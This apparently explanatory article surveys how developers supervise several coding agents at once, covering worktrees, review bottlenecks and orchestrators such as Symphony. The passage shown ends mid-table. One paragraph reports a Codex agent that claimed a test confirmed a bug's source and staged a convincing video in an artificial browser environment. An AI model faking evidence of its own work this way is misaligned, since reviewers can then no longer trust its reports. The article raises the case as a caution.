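# What practitioners report about running many coding agents in parallel since 2025

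## How one developer runs several coding agents at once

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task by reading files, editing code, running commands and testing the result. One developer can run several in parallel by giving each a separate task and supervising them while they work. This practice spread during 2025, once agents could work for minutes at a time without help. It resembles fleet supervision, in which one person or a small team oversees several robots, drones or vehicles that mostly run themselves.

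Some developers run a few agents and have a person read every change before it is merged into the main code. Others run many and use an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that hands out tasks, tracks them, restarts them and reports back to a person.

### From a task to a pull request

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs in a terminal, the text window where developers type commands. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the agent's work into three phases, gathering context, acting and checking the result, which repeat until the task is complete. When a developer types "fix the failing tests", the agent might run the tests to see which fail, read the error messages, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again. Each result shapes the next step, and one task can take dozens of steps. Depending on the settings, the agent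 may also ask permission before it edits a file or runs a command.

Each agent works in a session, a running conversation with a person that has its own task and its own memory of the work. A new session starts without the history of earlier ones. An agent in one session therefore has no access to what the developer told an agent in another, unless the developer puts it in a file that both read or lets the sessions exchange messages.

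The finished work is still in the agent's own copy of the code. To get it into the shared version, someone opens a pull request, which submits the proposed code changes for checks and review. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes this process for Codex, an agent that works on OpenAI's servers. The agent records its changes, then the developer inspects them alongside the logs and test results, and either asks for revisions or opens the pull request.

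The developer waits while an agent works on a task. OpenAI put the time at 1 to 30 minutes per task when it launched Codex in May 2025, and the developer Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex*, put it at about 8 to 10. That is a long time to sit and watch, but it's too short to start anything demanding. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several sessions, and the developers consistently said they opened another session because of this kind of idle time. "I don't wanna wait sequentially for things to happen," one said. Another recalled the old joke about programmers loafing while their code compiles, but with five or six agents running, this developer has no time to loaf and is "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

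### Three tickets, three sessions

Long and colleagues illustrate the practice with a developer who has three tickets, each a written request for one task: a feature in the user interface, a bug in the server code, and a set of tests. The developer gives each ticket its own Claude Code session. The feature session might then finish while the bug session asks a question and the test session stalls.

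Before any agent starts, the developer checks whether the three tickets can run in parallel. The rule in Anthropic's *Parallel sessions and subagents* is that tasks touching different files can run in parallel, while tasks that share files go to a single session, one after another. Tests meant to check the bug fix have to wait until the fix exists, so in this example the tests should cover some other part of the program. The developer also writes down what each agent needs to know, such as the relevant files, the constraints and what will count as done.

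Each session then gets a worktree, a separate working copy of one code repository (the project's files and their recorded history). *One Trunk, Many Branches* (Hoppe, 2026) describes how, without worktrees, two agents edit the same files, tests check states of the code that should never exist, and eventually nobody can tell which agent made which change. Because a worktree is a fresh copy, Anthropic reminds users to install the project's software libraries in it and to copy over private settings files, which the repository does not contain.

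The developer starts all three and turns to something else. A few minutes later, the bug session stops with a question. In a scenario that Long and colleagues wrote to demonstrate their own tool, the question is whether a data import that has used up its retries should fail altogether or skip the record. The answer depends on what the users want, so reading more code may not settle it, and the work waits for a reply. Claude Code's agent view, a screen that lists a developer's background sessions, moves the waiting session towards the top and displays its question. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer can reply from the list but must open the session to respond to a permission request.

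Typing an answer to an agent takes seconds. Context switching is the larger burden, because the developer has to leave one task and recall where another stood. One of the 14 interviewees concentrated on one window for a while, then went back to an earlier one and could neither remember nor find the instructions given there.

Meanwhile the agent in the feature session reports that it has finished, but someone still has to verify that. The developer looks at the result and, in the original example, sends the agent back to add a dark theme. When the agent finishes again, the developer checks the new result before a pull request is opened. Those who favor running a few agents and those who favor running many disagree about how closely to read the work at this point. Test results alone will not reveal quality drift, the gradual decline of a codebase through duplication, needless complexity or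 inconsistent design even though each change passes its checks.

The stalled test session is harder to notice. Agent view notifies the developer when a session needs input, finishes or fails, but an agent stuck behind a command that never returns may not trigger any of these notifications. The interviewees noticed stalls when a task ran too long, such as a deployment still going after ten minutes when it should take two or three. The developer then has to open the session, read the latest output, and decide whether to wait, correct the agent or start again. Long and colleagues list the four signals that most often prompted a person to step in: completion, a request for clarification, an error and an unexpected delay. Requests and errors needed an immediate response, yet people missed them most consistently.

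Last, the developer combines the three sets of changes and may meet a merge conflict, a clash between changes made separately. The version-control software flags a conflict if two agents changed the same lines of text, but it can miss a clash in behaviour. Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, describes one developer changing the form in which a service expects its requests while another writes code that still uses the old form. Here, the feature session could have made such a change while the test session wrote tests for the old version. Each set of changes works in its own worktree, but problems appear when they are combined. Hall points out that human colleagues caused each other this problem before the current tools existed.

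### What people count when they count agents

A developer who reports running ten agents may be counting the sessions they talk to, the worker agents that another agent or a program starts, or the threads (separate conversations) they opened over a day. Worker agents may never interact with a person, and most of the day's threads are no longer active by evening.

Counts of how many agents a developer runs at once vary widely depending on what is counted. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven technical staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, produced in January 2026. The heaviest user often had ten or more terminal sessions open. While at least one session was active, he averaged 2.32 main agents at work, or 2.74 including the subagents (Claude Code's name for worker agents)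 that they had started. His six colleagues averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 main agents. The seven staff produced about 42 transcripts per person per active day, though programs may have opened some of them.

Orchestration further widens the range of reported agent counts. *79 Claude Code subagents shared one git checkout with no worktrees* (rulestack, 2026) describes a single session that ran 79 subagents in about two hours on 10 November 2026, though not necessarily all at once. In *Seven Coding Agents. One Chat Window*, Zehentleitner (2026) had seven sessions building one product in parallel and dealt with them through a head agent, so it is unclear whether to count seven agents or one. jedi.be's *Parallel Coding Agents Are Changing the Developer Workflow* mentions people running "up to 15 different agents per project" but doesn't define an agent, which makes the figure hard to interpret.

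These counts can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A session that asks questions takes up a person's attention, a worker agent may report only to another agent, and a thread closed at ten in the morning needs no attention at noon. The counts also treat time differently. Jellyfish Research's *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* sorts Claude Code users by the most sessions they had active at once in a 30-day window, and 84% of them peaked at one or two, while METR's figures are averages over active time. Jellyfish also cannot detect subagents, so it would count rulestack's 79 as one.

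### From terminal windows to built-in orchestration

In 2025 developers mostly ran agents in parallel by opening more terminal windows or by sending tasks to cloud agents such as Codex. *New trend*, an issue of Gergely's Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, reports that by that autumn more engineers were starting several agents at once, including Willison, who had doubted the idea. Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* describes the terminal setup as a set of tabs plus "an overloaded mental ledger". GitHub's *Introducing Agent HQ* (2025) announced a common place for managing agents. Its mission control screen lets a developer assign tasks, watch the logs, pause an agent and open the resulting pull requests, according to GitHub's *How to orchestrate agents using mission control*.

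Around January 2026, developers were building their own orchestrators. The crudest was the "Ralph Wiggum" loop, which repeatedly feeds an agent the same prompt file until the work is done; METR's heaviest user ran it that month. By March, *The Code Agent Orchestra* (Osmani, 2026) had sorted the tools into helpers inside one session, orchestrators on the developer's machine (including Gas Town) and cloud agents. Large vendors then added similar features to their products. Anthropic dates agent view to the week of 11 May 2026, and GitHub (2026) followed in June with a Copilot desktop app that gives every session its own worktree. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes scripts, written by the agent, that run tens to hundreds of subagents in one session. InfoQ (2026) reported early reactions suggesting that dynamic workflows formalised what many developers had already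 assembled by hand. The feature has since left preview, and Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* lists a command that splits one large change among 5 to 30 subagents, each of which opens its own pull request.

### Where the evidence comes from

Much of the evidence comes from people who like working this way. Personal posts tend to describe a setup that worked, often one the writer had only recently started using, and few include measurements. Gergely had heard of success with parallel agents only from senior engineers. The practice may take experience, or he may hear mostly from senior engineers because his newsletter is for them.

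Company posts give more numbers, but the companies have a more obvious commercial interest in what they report. Anthropic warns that dynamic workflows use substantially more computing than an ordinary session, and it sells that computing. It also chose its own showcase projects. Statements against a seller's interest deserve more weight, such as OpenAI's advice at the Codex launch that users must still review all agent-written code by hand.

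Interviews can show what the work consists of, but they are a poor way to learn how common anything is. Long and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, recruited through a mailing list inside their own organisation and asked for people with extensive experience of running more than two sessions. Half of the 14 participants were PhD interns. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), another study of how experienced developers supervise agents, admitted only regular users who could bring their own task. Both designs miss people who tried and gave up. Still, all 14 of Long's participants described a burden of coordinating and monitoring, which is more convincing because they were enthusiasts.

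Surveys depend on people judging their own speed, and METR (2026) warns that such estimates can be quite unreliable. When METR tried to measure speed by experiment, keen AI users declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Some who worked on a second task while an agent handled the first found it hard to say how long either had taken. Usage logs like those of Jellyfish, which sells engineering analytics, don't rely on memory but cover only one product for one month.

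In the small controlled study, also by Long and colleagues, sixteen developers did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without ParallelPilot, a planning and monitoring screen the researchers had built. With it they completed tickets at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at peak, on average, but their sense of control did not improve significantly. The developers ran parallel agents in both conditions, so the result shows the effect of a better screen. Neither this study nor METR's experiment, which compared work with and without AI, compared using several agents with using one.

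## The case for a few agents, with a person reading every change

The first argument for keeping to a few agents is that reading code takes time. Suppose an agent finishes a change every ten minutes and its developer needs fifteen minutes to read one properly. After an hour, the agent has produced six changes and the developer has read four. With three agents, the developer has still read only four of the eighteen changes, which leaves fourteen waiting.

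In *Embracing the parallel coding agent lifestyle*, Willison (2025) called review speed "the natural bottleneck" and recalled asking what he could gain from more agents when he already struggled to keep up with one. Armin Ronacher, creator of the web framework Flask, told Gergely that autumn that he was starting fewer parallel agents than before because "it's only so much my mind can review".

Ronacher (2026) explains in *The Final Bottleneck* that this problem is new because writing code used to take longer than reviewing it, so teams had no reason to slow the writers down. By February 2026, OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, had more than 2,500 open pull requests. Ronacher compares adding capacity to buying a bigger bathtub, which still overflows if the tap keeps running. OpenClaw is an extreme case, since anyone can send a pull request to a popular open project. But Osmani, in *Own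 the Outer Loop*, cites June 2026 research by GitLab, which sells software for managing code. That research also found that review and validation are the current bottlenecks.

The argument depends on two assumptions: that a person has to read every change, and that the reading can't get much faster.

### Why a person should read it

One reason to read every change is responsibility. Matteo Collina, who maintains the web framework Fastify, writes on the blog Adventures in Nodeland: "When I ship code, my name is on it." If Fastify has a bug, Collina has to answer for it, whether a person or an agent wrote the faulty line. Ronacher expects to remain the bottleneck as long as he is accountable for the result. He doesn't think this has to last forever, and expects people to find other ways to take responsibility for what they ship.

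The other reason is that a developer needs to understand the code to decide what the agent should do next. Developers who write code by hand learn how it works as they go. When an agent writes it, as threedots.tech points out, they have to work that out afterwards and can miss edge cases they would have noticed while writing.

In *Vibing a Non-Trivial Ghostty Feature* (2025), Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, published all 16 agent sessions behind a new update notification. The work took him about eight hours. In one session, he asked an agent to complete the code connecting the notification to the updating software. The code worked, but he discarded it because it mixed separate concerns and stored information in the wrong place. When he studied it, he traced the trouble to the underlying data model, so he restructured that model by hand and then had agents build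 on the new version. A developer who had only checked that the feature worked would probably have kept the bad code and given the next agent a worse starting point.

Hashimoto also assigns work in small pieces, because they are easier to review and understand. He writes, "I'm not shipping code I don't understand," and he removes an agent's bug fix if he can't follow how it works.

### What Willison ran in parallel

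By October 2025 Willison was running several agents despite his doubts. He could still review and merge only one significant change at a time, but he had found four kinds of task he could start alongside it without much extra mental effort.

The first was research, such as finding out whether a library for collaborative editing would work with a Python server. The agent builds a rough version to answer the question, and the developer can then delete it. Willison also asked agents how existing code worked, such as where an application sets and reads its signed cookies, which requires no code changes. Small maintenance jobs produce code that the developer keeps, but the stakes are low. If the tests print a warning about an outdated feature, the agent can fix the cause and rerun them to check whether the warning is gone.

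Only the fourth kind, work that Willison had specified in detail, puts substantial new code into the product. That code still needs review, but the review is shorter. Someone reviewing unsolicited code has to work out what it is for, whether the project needs it and whether the approach is right. A developer who wrote the specification has already settled those questions and mostly needs to check that the agent followed it.

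So most of these tasks suit parallel work because they avoid the bottleneck by giving a person little to review. They don't show that anyone can read faster. The research and explanations still carry some risk. Willison recommends saving agents' explanations to paste into later prompts, and any mistake that nobody noticed would be pasted in too.

*Willison's 16 posts tagged "parallel-agents"* include a much more ambitious-looking example from November 2025, when he had six terminal windows open, each with an agent upgrading a different plugin for Datasette, his data-publishing tool. He called it "probably my most extreme case of parallel agents yet", but he gave all six agents the same prompt. He pointed them to a written upgrade guide, told them to get the tests passing and asked them to report any notable differences in the configuration files they replaced. He had made the decisions once,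 and could look for much the same changes in all six results.

Working on different problems at once was harder. Willison (2026) recounts in *My fireside chat about agentic engineering at the Pragmatic Summit* that in February 2026 he often had three projects going and switched to another whenever one would take ten minutes. After two hours of this he was done for the day. The same month he lost a feature because he couldn't remember which branch, worktree or cloud machine held it. It had been in a temporary folder that disappeared when his computer crashed, and Claude Code recovered it from the session logs.

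Willison told Lenny Rachitsky that spring, in the Lenny's Podcast episode *An AI state of the union*, that he can set four agents going, each on its own problem, and be "wiped out" by about eleven in the morning (Willison, 2026, *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny's Podcast*). His experience supports running only a few agents, and four is within the three to five sessions that OpenAI has given as a practical ceiling. But Willison was describing exhaustion rather than a backlog of unread code, and a developer could become exhausted even if every change is reviewed. Later surveys also report fatigue.

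### Hashimoto's one background agent

Hashimoto (2026), in *My AI Adoption Journey*, describes running only one agent in the background while he programs by hand. "I'm not [yet?] running multiple agents, and currently don't really want to," he wrote in February. With one agent, he could look after what he calls his "kind of stupid and yet mysteriously productive robot friend" and still do the deep work he enjoys.

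Hashimoto's main practical reason is that context switching is disruptive. He turns off the agent's notifications and looks at its work when he reaches a natural break. Willison told Rachitsky almost the opposite, that interruptions now disrupt him much less. They probably differ because they were doing different work between prompts. Willison's programming had come down to occasionally spending a couple of minutes telling an agent what to do next, while Hashimoto was still writing difficult code himself and could lose his train of thought.

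Hashimoto also had trouble finding enough good work for an agent. He wanted to have one running at all times, but managed it for perhaps 10 to 20% of a normal working day. He didn't want to run agents for the sake of running them. A second agent would mostly sit idle for a developer in that position, even if he could read its code quickly.

He did run several agents at once in the last half hour of the day. They surveyed software libraries, tried out vague ideas he never expected to ship, and sorted through reported issues and pull requests. He did not let them reply to anyone. The next morning he read the reports, chose the issues that an agent would almost certainly solve well, and gave them to an agent one at a time. Like Willison, he mostly used parallel agents for work that nobody had to review line by line.

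There are some signs, before and since, that Hashimoto has used agents more widely. In a 2025 interview with Zed, which makes a code editor, he described keeping several copies of Ghostty and running different models. An episode description from Fragmented Podcast in April 2026 mentions "Hail Mary prompts across twenty GitHub issues", which would fit his habit of sending agents to look for easy wins. Hashimoto (2026), in *Superlogical*, announced a company whose first product will be a terminal multiplexer, a program that keeps many terminal sessions running and lets the user move between them. Techzine's *HashiCorp founder Hashimoto launches Superlogical* lists agents working in parallel, scattered across separate systems, as part of the problem the company wants to solve. Hashimoto doesn't say there that he runs many coding agents himself, but he now has a commercial interest in people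 running many sessions.

### What professionals did in 2025

Willison and Hashimoto are well-known programmers who enjoy writing about their methods. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied a wider group in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. "Vibing" here means trusting an agent's code without carefully reviewing it. Between August and October 2025, the researchers watched 13 developers use agents for 45 minutes each, then interviewed them. They also analyzed 99 survey responses. Every participant had at least three years of professional experience.

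The observed developers gave their agents little work at a time. For the median developer, an agent carried out an average of 1.8 steps per prompt. Two developers had plans with at least 70 steps but never had an agent carry out more than six at once. Nine of the 13 developers reviewed every change. Three others, all working outside their usual field, let the agent lead and focused on its decisions and on whether the program behaved properly. The last used the agent to explain unfamiliar code and made the changes himself.

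However, a developer who gives each agent only one step per prompt could still run five agents in parallel. In the survey, 31 of the 99 respondents reported using multiple agents, and 17 of those 31 used them to work on tasks in parallel. The study is therefore good evidence that experienced developers kept close control of agents, but weaker evidence that they ran only a few at a time.

All 12 respondents who mentioned replacing human expertise or decisions considered agents unsuitable for it, and all eight who brought up high-stakes or privacy-sensitive work thought the same about that work. For business logic and other tasks that need knowledge of the field, 15 considered agents unsuitable and two considered them suitable. Opinion was more divided on high-level planning, with 13 in favor and 23 against. But 33 of 34 responses about small, simple tasks were positive. Nobody described agents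 as suitable for working entirely on their own, and one respondent wrote, "I am always reading the output and steering".

The survey invited 4,141 people active in AI-related projects on GitHub, and about 6% answered. The respondents liked the tools, with an average enjoyment rating of 5.1 out of 6, which probably makes their caution more telling.

But respondents were describing the models of 2025. Most of the observed developers used Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 or something older, and the fieldwork ended in October. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out the following month, and Willison considers them a turning point. He says an agent's code had mostly worked but needed close attention, whereas with the new models the agent did what he asked almost every time. Huang and colleagues accept that newer tools may reduce the need for line-by-line review, but they still expect production software to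 need human supervision.

### Still reading the diff in August 2026

James Russo, an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, was using much newer models and still reviewing their code. He says in *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever* (Russo, 2026) that he no longer writes code by hand and rarely opens a code file on his own machine. He usually first sees the code in a pull request, where he reads the diff (the lines added and removed) as he would for a colleague's work.

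Russo no longer watches the agent as it works. Around March 2026 he stopped approving every action himself and let Claude Code approve most of them automatically. He still discusses a plan with the agent before it starts, but he usually reads the summary in the chat and skips the full planning document. They agree on how to divide the work into pull requests small enough to understand. The agent then writes the code and runs the checks, and Russo reviews the result.

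Russo usually has five to ten sessions active, more than "a few agents" might suggest, and he says he ships more code than ever while also leading a team. But some of those sessions are for writing documents, analyzing data or thinking through strategy, which produce no diff. He doesn't say how many are for coding or how many pull requests he reads in a day. His account shows that one person can read every diff while running many sessions in parallel, particularly when much of the work isn't code, but it doesn't show how many coding agents one person can keep up with.

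### Whether reading every line is an old habit

Perhaps developers read every line only out of a habit formed when code was written slowly. A team that produced a few hundred lines a day had time to read them all. If the same team now produces several thousand, requiring someone to read every line may waste most of the agents' benefit, and a tired reviewer who skims the last thousand lines doesn't protect anyone from the mistakes in them.

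Willison himself came to accept much of this. In the April interview, he still described professionals as reviewing agents' code "really carefully", according to a transcript posted by his GitHub account, simonw. A month later, in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admitted that he no longer reviewed every line, even for production software. He expects Claude Code to correctly write a simple web service that runs a database query and returns the results.

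He compares this with his time as an engineering manager at larger organizations. If another team gave him a service for resizing images, he would read the instructions, start using it, and look at the code only if something went wrong. This is a serious problem for the argument from responsibility, because he was accountable for his product then too, yet nobody expected him to read every line of code it depended on.

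Other practitioners leave most or all of the code unread. Osmani quotes the developer Peter Steinberger, who watches the agent's output go by and sometimes looks at key parts, as saying "most code I don't read". *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) describes a security company whose agents write and test code with no human review. Willison was fascinated by the approach, but at the Pragmatic Summit he also called it "clear insanity" for a company that builds security software.

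The comparison with another team is imperfect, Willison points out, because those engineers had a professional reputation to protect and Claude Code doesn't. He also worries that each success makes him a little more careless, until he trusts an agent at the wrong moment. His trust covers the kinds of problem he has already seen agents handle. He built it over months of checking their work, so a developer who never reads the code would have much less reason to share it.

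Tests are unlikely to catch the sort of fault Hashimoto found, where the code works but has the wrong structure. Models have improved a great deal since October 2025, but Russo still finds them bad at recognizing when existing code needs reorganizing before anyone adds to it. There is separate evidence on how much damage unread code does in practice.

 

All of this supports reading changes according to risk, so a person doesn't have to read every line of a routine database query. *The Friction Is Your Judgment* (Ronacher and Poncela Cubeiro, 2026) recommends something close to this, with automatic checks for what a machine can verify and human review where speed is dangerous. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) adds that a solo developer with no users has different problems from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. Reviewing by risk shortens the queue but doesn't eliminate it,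 because risky changes still have to wait for someone to read them.

Willison and Alex Garcia worked this way in September 2026, when they responded to a security audit of Datasette. Willison (2026) reports that for most of the issues, one of them produced the tests that exposed the problem and the other produced the fix. Both had coding agents running different models, and they still wanted two people to look at each issue.

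## The case for many agents, managed through coordinating software

A developer running several agents has to steer the sessions as well as review the code. Developers who favor many agents argue that steering is what limits most people, and that little of it needs a person. A queue can hold the next task, and a program can restart a stalled session. The developer can then decide what is worth building and judge the results without talking to most of the agents.

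Coordinating software can help even if people review code no faster, because they can spend the time they save on steering agents doing more review. A bolder claim is that people can stop reading every diff and instead judge a finished result with good evidence attached. That depends on how much of the work they can specify beforehand, and on whether there is evidence besides the code that they can trust.

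### Where "three to five sessions" comes from

The usual figure for how many sessions one person can steer comes from a team at OpenAI. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes how the team set out in late 2025 to build an internal tool with no human-written code. Codex wrote every line, while the engineers worked on automated tests and other guardrails. Context switching then became the problem. Most people "could comfortably manage three to five sessions at a time", and productivity dropped beyond that. Engineers forgot which session was doing what, jumped between terminals to nudge agents back on track, and debugged long tasks that had stalled halfway.

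Alex Kotliarskyi, who built Symphony, says in *Building Symphony* that an engineer can manage at most five agents at once. He says even the smartest engineers lose track after working on half a dozen tasks for hours.

Both accounts give impressions from inside one company, without measurements, and both introduce software meant to remove the limit. But OpenAI sells Codex, so it had little to gain from admitting that people get lost when they run more than five sessions at once. The engineers were steering agents in a codebase designed for agents. Someone still writing difficult code by hand, as Hashimoto was, would probably reach the limit sooner.

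Imprint, a credit card company that doesn't sell an orchestrator, had a similar experience. According to *Trying the Software factory pattern* (2026), its engineers found worktrees too limiting in April and set up about ten workspaces on each developer's machine, each with its own copy of every repository. In June the company moved to a new issue tracker, partly so that everyone could see the tickets. Many turned out to be trivial, but there were too many to manage through sessions on developers' own machines. In July Imprint started rolling out an orchestrator it calls "Agent Fleet".

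### How Symphony handles a ticket

Symphony is the orchestrator that came out of the OpenAI team's trouble with context switching. OpenAI published it in April 2026, mainly as a written specification that a team can give to a coding agent to build its own version. Symphony's control panel is Linear, an ordinary issue tracker, which it uses as a state machine. Each ticket is in exactly one state, which determines what happens next. By default, "Todo" and "In Progress" call for an agent, while "Done", "Closed", "Cancelled" and "Duplicate" end the work. A person can start or stop an agent by changing a ticket's state.

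Suppose someone files a ticket about a bug in a checkout page. Symphony checks the tracker for tickets every 30 seconds by default. Before starting work on the new ticket, it confirms that no agent already has it and that the number of running agents is below the limit, which is ten by default. If several tickets are waiting, Symphony takes the one with the highest priority, or the oldest if priorities are tied. It then creates a workspace (a folder for that ticket alone) and starts a Codex session there. The prompt combines the ticket's text with the team's standing instructions, which are stored in a file in the repository.

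After each turn, Symphony checks the ticket again. If the ticket still needs an agent, Symphony continues the same session for up to 20 turns by default, then starts a new one in the same folder. The new session has the files but not the conversation history. The team added the limit because an old conversation can keep a model repeating itself without making progress.

Symphony also handles crashes. It retries a failed session after 10 seconds, then 20, then 40, and keeps doubling the wait up to five minutes. If a session shows no activity for five minutes, Symphony shuts it down and queues another attempt, so a developer doesn't have to notice that a test session has gone silent. This check detects only inactivity, so it misses an agent that is busy doing the wrong thing.

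Some tickets have to wait for others. The OpenAI team marked an upgrade of React, which builds the user interface, as blocked until a migration to the build tool Vite was complete, and the agents waited to start it. Kotliarskyi used the same rule for the much bigger job of replacing a homegrown framework. His first ticket asked only for an analysis and a plan. After he reviewed the plan, Symphony created more than 20 tickets arranged in phases, and the second phase could start once the first was finished. He only had to approve the plan, rather than start 20 sessions himself and keep track of their order.

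The agents can also file tickets. If one notices a performance problem outside its task, it writes a ticket for people to evaluate later. This keeps the current change small but gives people another list to go through.

### Judging the result without watching the work

A Symphony run often ends with the ticket in a state such as "Human Review", and the reviewer then gets a packet of evidence. Kotliarskyi and colleagues mention a product manager and a designer who file feature requests themselves and get back a video of the feature working in the real product, without having to download the code or run a session. Making the agents record their tests took some extra infrastructure, and Kotliarskyi found this the tricky part of delegating routine bug fixes. Once the infrastructure was in place, he finally felt in control of his time.

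A reviewer can judge a video quickly, and for many small features that is enough to settle the main question of whether the feature works. But a video won't show how the code is organized. For example, the update notification code that Hashimoto threw away worked, so it would have looked fine on video.

An agent can also fake the evidence. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the developer Dan Luu recalls asking Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible one and said a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video, and it convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. But when Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial browser environment to stage the failure. Luu thinks the model was GPT-5.0 or 5.1, which is old by now. Still, a recording is much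 stronger evidence if the agent can't choose where it is made, and the OpenAI team is right to want the real product on screen.

When an agent has gone badly wrong, Kotliarskyi rewrites the ticket and moves it to a state called "Rework". He has instructed Codex to start such tickets from scratch and avoid the earlier approach. This takes another run, but he doesn't have to work out why the first agent did what it did or get it to change course.

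Agents can still produce finished work faster than people review it. Symphony limits running agents to ten by default, but tickets waiting in "Human Review" don't count towards the limit. Osmani thinks a good system should stop production when human review falls behind. He likes a simple system at the software company Warp, where every incoming ticket gets one of four labels, such as "ready-to-implement" or "needs-info", and the label starts the next agent. The label also keeps two agents from claiming the same ticket and lets work queue.

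### What the OpenAI team gave up

With Symphony, the team lost the ability to correct an agent in the middle of a task. A developer in an interactive session can point out a misread request after two minutes, but a Symphony user may not see the mistake until the agent returns the whole result. Kotliarskyi and colleagues admit that some results completely missed the mark.

They left the result alone and fixed whatever had let the agent go wrong. They improved the documentation, added end-to-end tests and gave agents a way to operate the application in a browser. *Building Symphony* compares steering individual sessions to micromanagement. If Codex keeps making the same mistake, Kotliarskyi assumes the codebase is missing information Codex needs. This approach suits a team that will run hundreds of similar tasks, since one correction can help all of them, but stepping in is usually quicker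 for a developer with a single odd task.

They also found that Symphony doesn't suit ambiguous problems or those that need strong judgment, which still go to an engineer in an interactive session. Yet the same post says Symphony makes it much easier to start ambiguous work. I think both claims can be true, depending on what happens to the result. Kotliarskyi has filed tickets such as "What if we rewrite our backend in Rust?", where the team loses little if the attempt fails and may still learn something. If the team has to ship the result, someone needs to resolve the ambiguity first.

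StrongDM's *Techniques* recommends much the same division between interactive and fully specified work. The hard part is knowing which kind a task is before an agent has spent an hour on it.

Preparation also matters. When Kotliarskyi ran Symphony on a simple application with no agent-specific setup, the scheduler worked fine but the result was chaos. The OpenAI team had already spent months making its own code easy for agents to work on.

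### Groth's one-person company

Oskar Groth is the only person at Cindori, which makes Mac applications including Backdrop and Sensei. Before September 2026, he ran several agents by hand and passed all information between them himself. He read bug reports in his customer support thread, copied them into a coding thread, and tried to remember which agent was working on which part of the code. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes his fix, which starts with a new Codex app feature that lets one thread start others and send them messages.

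Groth splits the company's work into lanes, each an area or product with its own priorities. Backdrop, Sensei, marketing and customer support each have one. A lane can cover several repositories. For example, the backend, admin tool and web store share a lane because they have the same priorities and release rules.

Each lane has an orchestrator, an agent that passes work to other agents and follows up but builds nothing itself. Groth gives it ideas and answers its questions. Another orchestrator, named after the company, oversees all the lanes. It sends new work to the right lane, chases anything that has stalled, and gives Groth a digest every morning of what needs his attention.

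Agents that Groth calls owners do the building. Each is responsible for one outcome, which he defines as "a result worth independently prioritizing and accepting". Fixing the way a user's library syncs would be one outcome, even if it takes changes to a dozen files. An owner works in its own worktree on a task defined by a GitHub issue, then submits a pull request. A fresh agent reviews the change before it can be merged. Because the reviewer hasn't taken part in the owner's conversation, it has to judge the change without the reasoning behind it. It may still share the owner's blind spots, especially if both run on the same model.

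Questions that only Groth can answer go on a list called "Needs Oskar". In his diagram of the system, he reserves taste, direction and money for himself.

Symphony's scheduler is an ordinary program that follows fixed rules, while Groth's orchestrators are AI agents that can decide how to split up an idea or whether a question deserves his attention. They also depend more on the model. Groth used the arrangement in Codex for about a month and kept having to go into individual threads himself. It worked after he moved it to Claude Code with Opus 5.5. He says the setup was the same and credits the model for the difference.

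His agents then made more commits (recorded changes) to Backdrop in two weeks than he had in five years, yet Groth still calls himself the bottleneck. He used to carry messages between agents, which software could do for him. Now he decides what the company should make, what looks right and what to spend, and every lane sends those decisions to him. More agents would probably lengthen the "Needs Oskar" list. He could shorten it by letting the orchestrators decide more, but then he would have less say over his own products.

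### Fifty agents and the planning they need

In *One engineer, 50 agents*, Doerrfeld (2026) interviews Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, a coding product from Amazon Web Services. Kam says one engineer on the team might have as many as 50 agents running at once. Some plan while others write code, review it, fix it or open pull requests, so 50 agents may be working on fewer than 50 changes. The figure is a maximum, and Kam has a commercial interest in it because her company sells an orchestrator.

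Kam says that an agent with a narrow task can find a solution that is good for that task but "not great for everyone else". For example, two agents might each add a different way of storing user settings. Both would work, but the team would have two systems to maintain. Kam's engineers therefore spend much of their time preparing for agent runs by deciding how to split the work and writing down team conventions. They also try to design the software so that each agent is interrupted as little as possible.

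They also sort decisions by how hard they are to undo, using Amazon's terms "two-way door" and "one-way door". Kiro's Crew Apps, which extend the product, are a two-way door. They are loosely connected to the rest of the product, so the team can try many and drop the bad ones. The way Kiro handles memory is a one-way door, because it becomes hard to change once people rely on it. This resembles reading code according to risk, but the scrutiny comes earlier, when the team can still choose a different design.

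A much smaller team had to learn to plan this way after its orchestrator was running. Cate, one of two engineers at Twill, reports in *Is the software factory working?* (2026) that mechanical work such as adding tests and checks scales well with orchestration, but new features don't, because two people still have to work out what those features should be.

In *Seeing the bottlenecks in the software factory*, Cate (2026) explains that by November the system was producing about two pull requests an hour, but some work kept stalling at about 80% done. A program like Symphony can restart a session that goes silent, but it's harder to automate the judgment that a feature has sat nearly finished for too long. Cate searched the board for such features and pushed them to completion. Each large feature now needs a specification that a person reviews, ideally with sketches of the screens, before it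 is split into pieces for the orchestrator. Each also gets its own Claude session as product owner, separate from the orchestrator. Cate says progress on large features has since increased without slowing the small fixes.

### Gas Town

The most extreme version of this approach is Gas Town, which the veteran engineer and blogger Steve Yegge released in January 2026. It ran dozens of coding agents at once. Yegge told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that it grew out of managing agents by hand, which stops working once there are too many to keep track of in one's head.

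Gas Town gave every agent a role. Appleton, in *Gas Town's Agent Patterns, Design Bottlenecks, and Vibecoding at Scale*, offers a clearer guide than Yegge's own diagrams:

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
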